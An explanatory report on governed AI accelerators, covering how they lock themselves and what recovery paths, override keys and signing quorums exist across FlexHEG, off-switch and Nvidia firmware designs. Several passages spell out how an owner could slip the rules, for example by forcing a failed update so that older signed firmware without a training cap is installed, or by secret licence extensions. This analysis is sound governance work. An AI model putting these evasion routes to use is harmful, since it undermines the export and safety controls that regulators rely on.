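# Recovery paths and emergency override keys for AI chips that have locked themselves

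## How an AI chip can lock itself and what recovery means

A governed chip is an AI accelerator (a processor designed for training and running AI models) that enforces rules on its own use through its hardware or firmware. Firmware is software stored in a device's permanent memory. Researchers have proposed governed chips as a way to enforce export controls, safety regulations and international agreements on AI. The rules could cap the size of a training run, confine the chip to certain countries, or require a licence, which is a signed, expiring permission that the chip needs to keep working. When a rule is broken or a safety check fails, the chip goes into lockdown, a state in which it stops doing some or all work until a stated condition is met.

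A chip can also lock itself by mistake, for example because its maker ships a faulty update, a licensing office misses a renewal, or a tamper sensor reacts to a knock during maintenance. The owner then needs a recovery path, which is any way to return a chip that cannot run normally to a working state. An override key, or break-glass key, lifts a restriction in an emergency without meeting its conditions. Either one may also free a chip that locked for good reason, and the owner may be the one with a motive to free it.

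No one is known to operate a fleet of fully governed chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose FlexHEG, a design that adds a supervising processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to each AI chip. They expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report on an August 2024 workshop and list open research questions for every mechanism they discuss. Some components are already on the market, including AI chips that encrypt their data in hardware. Evidence on what happens when a governed chip locks, however, has to come from designs on paper and from other devices that lock and need reopening, such as servers, laptops, phones and game consoles.

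### Secure boot and rollback protection

Secure boot begins when a chip powers on and runs its boot ROM, code that the maker fixes at manufacture and nobody can patch afterwards. The boot ROM loads the next piece of firmware and checks its digital signature. Only the holder of a private key, normally the chip's maker, can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way; otherwise, start-up stops.

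Every check in the sequence relies on an earlier one, back to a small block of hardware and firmware called the root of trust, which usually includes the boot ROM. Nothing checks the root of trust, so makers prefer to put it in memory that no attacker can rewrite. The maker cannot rewrite that memory either, so a bug in a boot ROM stays for the life of the chip.

A valid signature shows who issued a piece of firmware and that nobody has altered it, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. An old version with a known security flaw still carries the maker's genuine signature, so secure boot alone would accept it. To prevent this, a chip with rollback protection keeps a version number in protected memory and refuses firmware older than that number. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues security weaknesses, recommends keeping the number in hardware such as fuses, which are tiny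 links on the chip that can change only once. An attacker who could lower the number could bring back old flaws, and one who could raise it could cause a lockdown by making the device refuse every future upgrade.

The maker must also choose when the number goes up. MITRE notes in its guidance on embedded devices that if the number rises as soon as an update installs, attackers have no window in which to reinstall the old version, but users cannot return to it either if the new one is faulty. The vendor can still help by reissuing the old code under a higher version number. Alternatively, the number can rise only after an authorised management service signals that the new version has no identified faults. Until then, both the user and an attacker can return the device to the earlier version.

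Under k-of-n approval, an action needs valid signatures from at least k of n named parties. With a 3-of-5 rule for unlocking chips, two parties could not unlock a chip by themselves, and losing two keys would not stop the other three parties from doing so. Petrie and colleagues allow for a quorum of states to set a chip's rules this way.

### Five kinds of lockdown

In the mildest case, a rule blocks a particular job, perhaps because the training run is larger than the rules permit. The chip otherwise works normally and can run other jobs. The operator can change the job or obtain the missing approval. If the rule itself is wrong, whoever controls the ruleset has to issue a corrected one. The approval or corrected ruleset can be sent over the ordinary network connection, because the firmware that receives and verifies signed messages is still running.

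An expired licence stops more of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only while it holds a valid licence. A new licence ends the lockdown, but part of the chip must keep running to receive it, verify its signature and check that it is current. The harder problem is that the issuer may lose its signing key, go out of business or decline to renew, leaving the owner with undamaged hardware that they can't use. A missed update can also disable a chip. In the FlexHEG proposal, the supervising processor could block a chip that has not installed new firmware for, say, three months, and installing the update would unblock it.

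When firmware fails to boot after an update, the chip can no longer run the code that would normally fetch the repair. The update may contain a bug, or the power may have failed while it was being written. If the damaged file no longer matches its signature, secure boot stops the chip, as it is designed to. Recovery requires something that does not depend on the broken firmware: a second copy in protected memory, a small recovery mode in the boot ROM, or another device that can write firmware from outside. In a server, that device is often the baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer that manages the machine through an "out-of-band" channel, which works even when the main system is down. Designers must build in one of these options before the failure. *Setting the Security Standard for OCP Hardware* (Lagar-Cavilla, 2022) states that the Open Compute Project, an industry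 body for data-centre hardware, requires that a secure boot failure not leave a device unrecoverable. The project's document on recovery was still in preparation at the time.

When a tamper sensor wipes a chip's keys, the chip still works but can no longer prove its identity. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, an attempt to open the enclosure erases all secrets inside it, including the private key the chip uses to sign claims about its own use. Because that key existed nowhere else, no signed message can restore it. Someone trusted would have to inspect the chip, establish that the alarm was false, and install a new key, probably in a factory or a secure workshop. Any data that only the old keys could decrypt would stay lost. Whether this counts as recovery is partly a matter of definition, because other parties would still have to accept that the new key belongs to an unmodified chip.

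A tamper response can also destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues mention an optional setting that would blow a large number of microscopic fuses and leave the AI chip permanently inoperable. The only remedy would be to buy a replacement and wait for it to arrive, even after a false alarm, so preventing mistakes depends entirely on the sensor and the circuit behind it. Petrie and colleagues would separate that circuit from the supervising processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

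### Recovery and override

Recovery returns a locked chip to work with its rules still in force, while an override does so with some or all of them lifted. If a chip's licence has expired, a new licence is a recovery, and a command that turns off the licence check is an override. The two look much alike to the operator because the machine starts computing again in both cases.

People can have legitimate reasons to want an override. If the only body that could renew a licence no longer exists, recovery is impossible, and lifting the licence requirement may be the only way to keep the hardware in use. An unintended override is more worrying, and it arises when a recovery path accepts the wrong firmware.

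A hypothetical governed chip runs firmware version 7, which caps the size of training runs. The maker also signed version 4, which predates the cap. An update to version 8 fails and the chip no longer boots, so a technician starts its recovery mode, which accepts any firmware the maker has signed. If the technician installs version 4 instead of version 7, the chip will run without the cap, even though nobody has stolen a key or forged a signature. Factory test firmware that the maker signed without the restrictions would have the same effect. An owner who wanted to escape the cap would then have a reason to make an update fail.

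The obvious fix is to apply rollback protection in recovery mode as well, but if the failed update had already raised the stored number to 8, the chip would then reject version 7 too. It would stay locked until the maker signed a version 9, which could be version 7 renumbered. The wait would depend on the maker, and if the maker no longer existed, the chip would stay locked permanently.

Attackers have used older firmware to compromise ordinary devices. MITRE's *TID-216*, an entry on devices that permit rollbacks, describes how the hacking group BlackTech downgraded firmware and used the older version's flaws to gain lasting access to company networks. It also lists flaws in a Diebold Nixdorf product that let an attacker bypass the rollback check and install firmware with known vulnerabilities. The attackers in those cases were outsiders, but on a governed chip the party who benefits from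 the old version may be the owner, who has physical access and plenty of time.

### What NIST SP 800-193 requires

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), also known as SP 800-193, is the main general guideline on firmware recovery. NIST, the US standards institute, released it in May 2018, and companies follow it voluntarily. NIST does not appear to have revised it since. Its 2 March 2026 list of current drafts contains no new version, and OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for roots of trust, still builds on the 2018 guideline. The public draft (Regenscheid, 2017) sets out detailed requirements for protection, detection and recovery, which the final text may word differently. The draft covers PCs, servers and network equipment, and includes graphics processors among the devices concerned. Its definition of corruption includes attacks,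 programming errors, user accidents and power failures.

Protection means that nobody can change firmware except through an update mechanism that verifies a signature before the update takes effect. The draft makes one exception, for an authorised person who physically touches the machine. The update mechanism must also be able to block an unauthorised return to an earlier version that has a security weakness.

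Detection means that the device checks its firmware before running it, using a signature or a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file). The part that does the checking must survive a successful attack on that firmware and be able to start a recovery if it finds corruption.

A locked device can recover by installing a recovery image, a copy of the firmware that replaces the damaged one. The chip maker Microchip's *4.3 Mutable Code/Data Recovery* notes that this may be a limited version that only starts a proper update. The draft requires the image to be authentic. If the device stores the image locally, it must protect it from unauthorised changes and let it change only through the signed updates or hands-on procedure used for other firmware. If the image comes from elsewhere, the device must verify it before installing it. An attack that ruins the main firmware must not by itself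 make the device unrecoverable, so the draft recommends protecting the image independently of the running firmware. It also recommends logging each recovery and, where practical, providing a way to keep the damaged firmware as evidence.

A maker can meet only some of the requirements for protection, detection and recovery. AMI, a firmware vendor, explains that a "Protected" platform meets the protection requirements but may be unable to repair itself fully, while a "Recoverable" platform meets the detection and recovery requirements. Only a "Resilient" platform meets all three.

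The requirements leave several gaps for a governed chip. The draft recommends ("should") but does not require ("shall") that a recovery process guard against a return to an earlier version with a security weakness. Even a maker who follows this recommendation could allow a return to version 4 in the example above, which lacks the cap but might have no security weakness.

The draft has a second gap, which concerns settings. It requires that a device be able to restore its critical data (the stored settings it needs to start and recover correctly) to factory defaults. If a governed chip received its first ruleset after leaving the factory, a compliant reset could erase the rules. To prevent this, its maker would have to include a baseline ruleset in the defaults or store the rules where a reset does not reach.

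Both gaps exist because the guideline is meant to defend a machine on behalf of the people who run it. The draft recommends that a platform administrator be able to force a recovery, and it treats an authorised person at the machine as trusted. That is sensible for an ordinary server. But the administrator of a governed chip usually works for the owner, whom the rules are meant to bind, so a designer who copied these provisions unchanged would let the owner start the recovery process at will. What the owner could do with it would depend on which firmware and settings the process accepts.

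## What off-switch and FlexHEG designs say about unlocking chips

The published designs for governed chips deal mostly with lockdowns that a signed message can end, such as those caused by an expired licence or a missed update. Recovery depends on who can sign the message and whether it can reach a chip that has stopped working. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the engineering behind FlexHEG.

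### The guarantee processor and its updates

Petrie and Aarne call FlexHEG's supervising processor a guarantee processor. It monitors what the AI chip is doing and can block work that breaks the rules. It could sit on the AI chip itself, on the network card or in place of the server's BMC. For stronger enforcement, they would put it on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. An owner would find it hard to bypass the processor there, but if it broke down, the AI chip would stop too.

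One remedy is to run the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and take a majority vote when their outputs differ, so that two working processors could outvote a faulty one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider using two processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and locking the device whenever the processors' outputs differ. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, but a single defective processor could lock the device.

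The guarantee processor accepts new firmware or rules only with k-of-n approval. It hashes the update, counts the valid signatures attached to it, and accepts the update once it reaches k. It ignores signatures from unknown parties and from parties it has already counted. Petrie and Aarne would vary k with the size of the change, so a whole-system update might need a supermajority, while a small adjustment within a set range might need fewer signatures.

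An update can also change who the n parties are and how many of them must sign. This lets the parties replace a lost or stolen key, as long as enough of them still hold their own. But a badly written update could name keys that nobody holds, and the chip would then accept no further updates.

Owners could avoid a stricter update by not installing it. To prevent this, each chip could require a licence that states the lowest firmware version it may run. The guarantee processor would block the AI chip if the licence expired or the installed firmware was older than the stated minimum. Licences can be delivered by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, one-way links that could carry licences into an isolated data centre without letting data out.

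An issuer can set a lower minimum firmware version in a chip's next licence, whereas the chip cannot lower its stored rollback number. If version 9 of the firmware crashed on some machines, the issuer could send them licences that allow version 8, provided that their rollback numbers had not yet moved past 8. An issuer could also permit a version that lacks a newer rule, whether by mistake or as a favour.

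The length of a licence also sets a grace period. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months, and a chip could keep working for up to three months after the licence issuer disappeared. Shorter licences would enforce new rules sooner but leave less time to repair a broken licensing service.

### When the approvers disagree

Aarne and Petrie apply this scheme to an agreement between states. In their basic version, every approver (probably a major state or group of states) must sign each firmware update, and each update expires after a period such as three months. If the approvers cannot agree on the next update, every chip under the agreement locks when the current one expires. This would be especially dangerous if one state had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because it could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

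The proposed solution is a lifetime extension, a signed message that keeps the current firmware valid for longer and needs fewer signatures than an update. If three states are approvers and any one can sign an extension, no state can force a lockdown alone. But a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old firmware in its own data centres. If an extension needs two signatures, that state would need an accomplice, but two states could threaten to withhold their signatures until the third met their demands.

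When k of n parties must sign, k signatures unlock the chips and n − k + 1 refusals lock them. If k is 1, every party must refuse before the chips lock, and if k equals n, a single refusal is enough. A higher k gives more protection against a secret or stolen signature, but makes it easier for a dispute or a lost key to lock the chips.

Aarne and Petrie offer some partial remedies for secret extensions. Chips could prove which firmware they are running, although a state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit. Each approver could also keep its signing key in a tamper-resistant device that numbers everything it signs, so that the key could not sign two conflicting approvals. They leave the device's details to further research.

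An extension cannot help a guarantee processor whose own firmware will not boot. That processor needs a recovery image of the kind NIST's guideline describes.

### A fallback that nobody can revoke

A chip whose firmware or licence has expired could also keep doing limited work instead of stopping. Petrie and Aarne propose that it fall back to a minimal version of the rules that partly throttles the chip and that no later update can revoke.

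Petrie and colleagues call the fallback a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation in a cluster that is too small to be dangerous and whose outside connection is too slow for it to be used as part of a larger cluster. It might also allow particular workloads that an authority has signed as safe, such as running an approved model.

The fallback must allow enough to be useful without making the rules pointless, and that level is difficult to choose. Petrie and Aarne also raise a more serious objection to their own idea, that nobody could patch a security flaw in the fallback without the users' cooperation.

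Owners of a chip without a fallback must eventually install a patch, because the chip stops if they don't. A chip with a fallback keeps working under the baseline rules even without the patch. If a flaw let an owner join many small clusters into a large one, the owner could decline every later update and keep using the flaw for as long as the hardware lasted.

Aarne and Petrie think a fallback broad enough for most uses other than AI research and development could make lifetime extensions unnecessary, but they expect such a fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions of FlexHEG. The first chips might therefore stop completely when their firmware expires and restart only with a signed extension or a new update.

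### Offline licensing in firmware

FlexHEG would need new or modified hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler form of offline licensing that chip makers might add to existing chips through a firmware update. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its H100 AI chip already has the necessary signature checks and rollback protection, but it is unclear how much spare protected memory the chip has.

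Each licence is a small file that names one chip, allows it a number of clock cycles, and carries an ID number and the regulator's signature. When the chip starts, it checks its memory for an unused licence. If it finds one, it verifies the signature and the chip's identity, records the ID so that the licence can't be reused, and adds the cycles to its allowance. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it has none, it does no computing until one arrives. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second.

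A chip loses the rest of its current allowance when the power goes off. But it can store several licences, so after a power cut it could start on the next one without contacting the regulator. Stored licences would also help an owner whom the regulator had deliberately cut off. To discourage stockpiling, a regulator could demand proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more, but this would leave honest owners with fewer spare licences to protect them during an outage.

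The chip's record of used licences may have a fixed capacity. Petrie would prefer to keep it in fuses, because an attacker cannot reset them, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused ones. If each licence took one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept only 100 licences. Licences of just under six days would use up the fuses in about 19 months, or sooner if power cuts wasted some licences, and the chip could then never accept another. Longer licences would make the fuses last longer, but each power cut would destroy a larger allowance.

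For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggests that the chip send a request containing random data each time it starts, then wait for the regulator to sign it. A later design builds this exchange into the chip's circuits.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single check in firmware with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the AI chip. Each block controls a function the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block would take about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working logic beside them.

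When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero, and the logic it controls does not run. Each block then generates a new 128-bit random number. A small controller on the chip collects these numbers and sends them, probably through the owner, to an authorizer, which might be a regulator or a group of states. The authorizer signs a licence for each number. The controller passes each licence back to its block, which verifies the signature against a public key built into the circuit. If the signature is valid and the licence matches the number, the block raises its allowance by a specified amount. Each operation uses one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip again. An owner cannot use a licence twice, because the block generates a new random number for each licence.

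The blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, including the controller that carries their messages. If the controller's firmware failed, a technician could therefore safely install any replacement that delivered the messages, because even an old or altered version would not unlock the chip.

The blocks are much harder to repair, because nobody can patch a fixed circuit. Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects the methods chip makers use to test other circuits to reduce the risk. Even rare failures would matter on a chip with many blocks. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, and the chip could not work around a failed block, a chip with 1,000 blocks would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and a chip with 10,000 blocks about 1 in 100.

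Petrie suggests adding detectors that reset a block's allowance if they sense an attack on its power supply. After a false alarm, the block would only need a new licence. This would do less harm than a false alarm in FlexHEG, which would erase the chip's identity key.

### Restarting 100,000 chips

Petrie recommends chip licences that last for days, which would leave time after a network failure to restore the connection or find another route. Emergency out-of-band routes could include satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

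Long licences help only while the chips have power, because a power cut resets every allowance to zero, even if it had days left. If a storm cut off both the power and the network, a data centre would be unable to compute when the electricity came back until someone had carried the random numbers out and brought the licences in.

Suppose a data centre has to restart 100,000 chips with 1,000 security blocks each. The authorizer must sign 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million licences. Petrie does not specify the size of a signature, but the proposed algorithm commonly produces 64-byte signatures, which would total 6.4 GB. The random numbers sent to the authorizer, at 16 bytes each, would add 1.6 GB. Either file would fit on a USB stick, and a connection of one gigabit per second could deliver the signatures in under a minute.

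Producing the signatures could take much longer. In a calculation about repeated random numbers, Petrie assumes that each block uses two licences a day. At that rate, this data centre would need 200 million a day, or about 2,300 a second. A signing service with exactly that capacity would need 12 hours to restart the data centre, even with no other customers. At 10,000 signatures a second, it would need just under three hours. If three parties each had to sign every licence separately, the signatures would total 19.2 GB. Nobody could examine 100 million random numbers by hand, so people would have to approve a list of chips and leave the signing to machines.

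A second power cut during the wait might make the new licences useless. The paper does not specify whether a block keeps its random number when the power fails. Its main design does not rely on permanent memory in the blocks, so the number would probably be lost. The courier could then return with 100 million licences signed for the old numbers, and no chip would accept them. To be safe, the owner would have to keep every chip powered until the courier came back.

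Petrie also describes a type of block that would probably avoid this problem. It uses a permanent ID and a counter instead of a random number generator, and advances the counter each time it uses a licence. A power cut therefore wouldn't change the number. Because the next values are predictable, the authorizer could sign a few licences in advance for emergencies, although the owner could stockpile those too.

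These blocks allow only a limited number of restarts. Petrie estimates that 2,000 bits of write-once memory would be enough for daily licences over five years. Daily renewal would use about 1,825 of them and leave about 175 for restarts, or 35 a year.

Another type of block uses no cryptography and shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer. Each licence reveals 50 of them, so every unplanned restart makes the next licence easier to guess. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years. Monthly renewals would use 60, leaving 40 for restarts, or eight a year. Petrie recommends mixing several types of block on one chip so that no single weakness is enough to unlock it. The chip would then need valid licences for all of them, so it could restart only as many times as the type with the fewest restarts left allowed.

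### Lost and stolen signing keys

A chip can verify that a licence is genuine but cannot check why the authorizer signed it. The authorizer's private key is therefore already a master override. Whoever holds it can unlock any chip that has locked for lack of a licence, whether or not the owner has met the conditions. A separate break-glass key for expired licences would add little except the risk that it too could be stolen. Neither key would recover a chip with broken firmware or a defective security block.

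Petrie considers what would happen if an attacker destroyed or stole the key. Destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. The proposed defences are encrypted backups in several places, strict physical security, and hardware security modules, which are devices that use a key without revealing it. A thief with the key could sign unlimited licences. Requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips could limit this danger. Each additional backup makes it less likely that every copy will be destroyed, but adds another place from which the key could be stolen.

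How much damage a lost key does depends on where the chip stores the matching public key:

| Design | Where the public key is | If every copy of the private key is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | In firmware that the chip maker signs | The maker can issue new firmware with a different key |
| FlexHEG | In the guarantee processor, on a list that updates can change | The other parties can replace the key if they can still gather enough signatures |
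| Embedded off-switch | In the circuit itself | Nobody can license the chips that depend on that key |

A party that can replace a key can also take control of the chip. With offline licensing in firmware, the chip maker could replace the key to rescue owners whose regulator had ceased to exist, but it could also install its own key and act as the regulator. Anyone who stole the maker's firmware key could do the same. The embedded off-switch's public key can't be replaced because it is part of the circuit, a design Petrie chose to prevent accidental or deliberate misconfiguration. This also means that nobody can revoke a stolen key on chips already in use.

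FlexHEG falls in between, depending on its voting rule. If every approver had to sign each update, one lost key would block all further updates, including the one needed to replace that key. A majority of the approvers might still be able to extend the current firmware, in which case the chips would keep running but nobody could fix a flaw in them.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement opposing kill switches and backdoors in chips. The usual security argument for this position is that attackers may eventually use theft, coercion or a software flaw to gain control of any built-in mechanism for disabling a chip.

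The designers have a fairly good answer to secret backdoors. Petrie and colleagues want the whole FlexHEG design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it. For the embedded off-switch, Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits to look for unauthorised changes. The main type of security block stores only a public key, so it contains no secret for an attacker to extract. The chip stops when permission fails to arrive, so there is no "stop" command for a hacker to send. Petrie and colleagues note that such a command would be unreliable anyway, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block it.

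Petrie and colleagues have a weaker answer on kill switches. An authorizer can still stop chips by declining to sign, and an attacker who shut down the signing service for long enough would also stop them. Petrie and colleagues describe a general operating licence as a remote off-switch.

The designers' main protection is to divide the power to sign licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But any one of those states could then unlock every chip. Requiring licences from more states would make unauthorised unlocking harder, but it would also let fewer states cause a lockdown by refusing to sign. Nvidia's objection is therefore still reasonable for a customer who does not trust the signers, however many there are.

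### Which US measures could lock a chip

The United States has so far concentrated on locating chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

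On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for refusing to use it.

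As TecnoAndroid describes it, Fleet Intelligence cannot lock a chip, because the program on the server only reads data. Nvidia or a government could still use its findings to act against an owner, for example by refusing further sales.

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. The bill would also require chip makers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Around the start of December 2026, several lawmakers hoped to attach this and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill.

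Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the location checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

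The Chip Security Act would not lock chips either. Before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Foster wanted rules to track chips and to stop them from booting without a proper licence. The draft bill left out the boot restriction. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also postpones performance throttling until after a feasibility study.

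Foster plans to return to licensing with a bill he intends to introduce in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays the MIT Technology Review report. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

Of the three measures, this is the only one that could lock a chip. Its effect would depend largely on what "connecting" means and how often the chip has to check its licence. If it checks only before joining a network, a chip without a licence might still work alone. If it checks every time it starts, as Foster's original plan implied, the data centre would need licences to restart its chips after each power cut. In that case, the bill would have to settle whether a chip can use a licence stored in advance or must wait for a new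 one.

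## Nvidia data-centre servers: two firmware copies and automatic fallback

A new licence cannot help a chip whose firmware will not start. To guard against failed updates, Nvidia gives many components in its data-centre servers two copies of their firmware, each in its own reserved area (partition) of flash memory. If one copy fails, the component can start from the other. This suits an owner who wants the newest firmware to work, but on a governed chip the other copy may contain older rules that the owner would rather keep.

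### Updating one partition at a time

Nvidia's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations* describes how to update the firmware on the BlueField-3, a network card with its own small computer. The card runs from its active partition, and an update writes the new firmware to the inactive one. The card then restarts from the new copy. If it boots successfully, it overwrites the old version in the other partition with the new one, a step known as the background copy. A power cut partway through the update would therefore spoil only the inactive copy, and the operator could try again.

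A separate chip on the circuit board, the external root of trust (ERoT), protects the component's firmware and has two partitions for its own firmware. A respondent in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* says that the ERoT and a boot ROM inside the AI chip both authenticate the firmware of the AI chip's security processor.

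One server can contain several ERoTs. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 AI chips, divided into trays of four. The *DGX GB200 Firmware Update Guide* (Nvidia, 2025) lists six ERoTs on one such tray: two for BMCs, two for the main processors and two for FPGAs, which are reprogrammable control chips. It lists none for the AI chips themselves. A governed chip could use the same arrangement for the firmware that contains its rules, but its maker would have to design it in.

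### What the background copy changes

Before the background copy, a component has in reserve an older firmware version that has already run on the same machine. Afterwards, both partitions hold the new version. If a flash cell fails and damages one copy, the other still works, but any bug in the new version is in both copies.

The BlueField-3 waits for a successful boot before copying new firmware to its second partition, so a version that fails immediately never reaches that partition, but one with a slower fault would. In release notes for the DGX B300, a server with eight AI chips, Nvidia describes a firmware bug that made the AI chips' driver hang after about 60 days of continuous running. If a component with two partitions had a bug like this, the background copy, which takes minutes, would have overwritten the older version about two months before anyone noticed the fault.

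Nvidia has a command for GB200 and GB300 racks that starts a background copy of the firmware and then compares the two versions every 20 seconds. In the example in Nvidia's *Background Copy for Targeted Components*, the versions matched after about seven and a half minutes.

Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B200, another eight-chip server, tells operators to check the background copy status after updating the tray that holds the AI chips. They query the ERoT of the tray's BMC, look for the status "Completed", and then restart the system. The *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B300 has the same check, also before the restart. Neither guide explains whether "Completed" refers to the new firmware or to a copy made after an earlier update. If it refers to the new firmware, both partitions could already hold a version that has never booted.

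On both servers, operators themselves start the copying between partitions for the main BMC and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processors. They do this after confirming that the new versions are installed, and only if the two partitions differ. An operator could keep the old version in reserve for a month by delaying the copying. On a governed chip, that would let the owner decide how long the old rules remained available.

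A verifier can use the ERoT to check what is in both partitions. Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements* lists the values that each ERoT in a switch tray reports, including a hash of the firmware in each partition, the security version number of each copy, and a hash of the fuses that hold the minimum version. Nvidia's published reference values are for two identical partitions, so a machine with an older version in reserve would not match them. A regulator could use such a mismatch to find owners who were keeping firmware with old rules, but requiring a match at all times would also make honest owners give up their fallback.

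The background copy does not stop anyone from reinstalling the older version. Preventing that requires rollback protection, or at least a maker's refusal to support the older version. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* tells customers using its Secure AI features on Hopper servers that they cannot count on returning from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

Some DGX B200 servers with old AI chip firmware must install an intermediate version before the latest one, because the data structures are incompatible and a direct update might fail. A governed chip that had fallen back several versions might likewise need two updates to return to the current rules.

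### How DRIVE OS chooses between copies

Nvidia's server guides cover the copying in more detail than the decision to fall back. The company documents that decision step by step for DRIVE OS, its software for computers in cars. *Recovery Mechanism* covers two older chips, Parker and Xavier, and *Using the Bootloader Recovery Mechanism* describes much the same process in a later release.

These computers load several pieces of firmware as they start, and some pieces work only with matching versions of others. If the power failed halfway through an update, a computer could end up with new power-management firmware and an old operating-system kernel. Nvidia therefore groups compatible pieces into a complete set called a boot chain and stores two such sets, A and B. The computer loads everything from a single chain.

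On Xavier, start-up works as follows:

1. The boot ROM looks for a table of settings for early start-up. If one copy of the table is damaged, it tries the next, up to a maximum of 64. If none is valid, the chip enters forced recovery mode, in which it waits for someone to supply firmware from outside.
2. The boot ROM chooses a chain and loads the first program from it. If that fails, it tries the other chain, and if that fails too, it enters forced recovery mode.
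3. Each program then loads the next piece from the same chain. If a piece fails its signature check or the device cannot read it, the program can mark the chain as bad, switch to the other one and restart.
4. If the other chain already has a bad mark, the device stops switching and either enters forced recovery mode or hangs.

Two settings, which Nvidia calls soft fuses, control what happens in the last two steps. They are entries in the boot table, not physical fuses.

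| Switch chains? | Enter recovery? | When one chain fails | When both chains fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Restart from the other chain | Forced recovery mode |
| Yes | No | Restart from the other chain | Hang |
| No | Yes | Forced recovery mode | The device never tries the other chain |
| No | No | Hang | The device never tries the other chain |

A governed chip's maker might choose "No" for both settings, so that a failure never leads to older rules or to a recovery mode. One damaged file would then be enough to stop the chip. The chip could still enter recovery mode, because the boot ROM ignores the settings and enters that mode if it cannot load the first program from either chain. Recovery mode itself therefore has to be secure, and on an earlier Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1, it had a flaw that nobody could patch.

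A device with two chains can still fail to boot. If the power-management firmware is damaged in chain A and the kernel in chain B, the device cannot start, even though it has a good copy of every piece. It does not combine pieces from different chains because they might not be compatible.

Newer releases allow up to four firmware copies, or boot chains, per device, according to Nvidia's *Boot ROM Core Concept*. When one chain fails, the device restarts and tries the next. Each extra chain makes a complete failure less likely, but on a governed chip it could also preserve another old set of rules.

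A device can also change chains without a failure. On Xavier, a user with sufficient privileges can select a chain and restart. Where several operating systems share the device, Nvidia lets only one of them make this choice. A governed chip would need to keep its owner from making the choice at all, because otherwise the owner could return to the old rules without causing a failure.

Rollback protection could make the second chain useless if the device raised its minimum version too early. Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes how DRIVE OS avoids this. The device compares the versions in its two chains and raises the minimum only as far as the lower one, so both can still start. If chain A has version 7 of a program and chain B has version 8, the minimum can rise no higher than 7 until chain A also has version 8. Nvidia's *Updating the Configuration File* gives a similar rule for one component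 in current releases, where the number in the fuses rises only after every chain has the new version.

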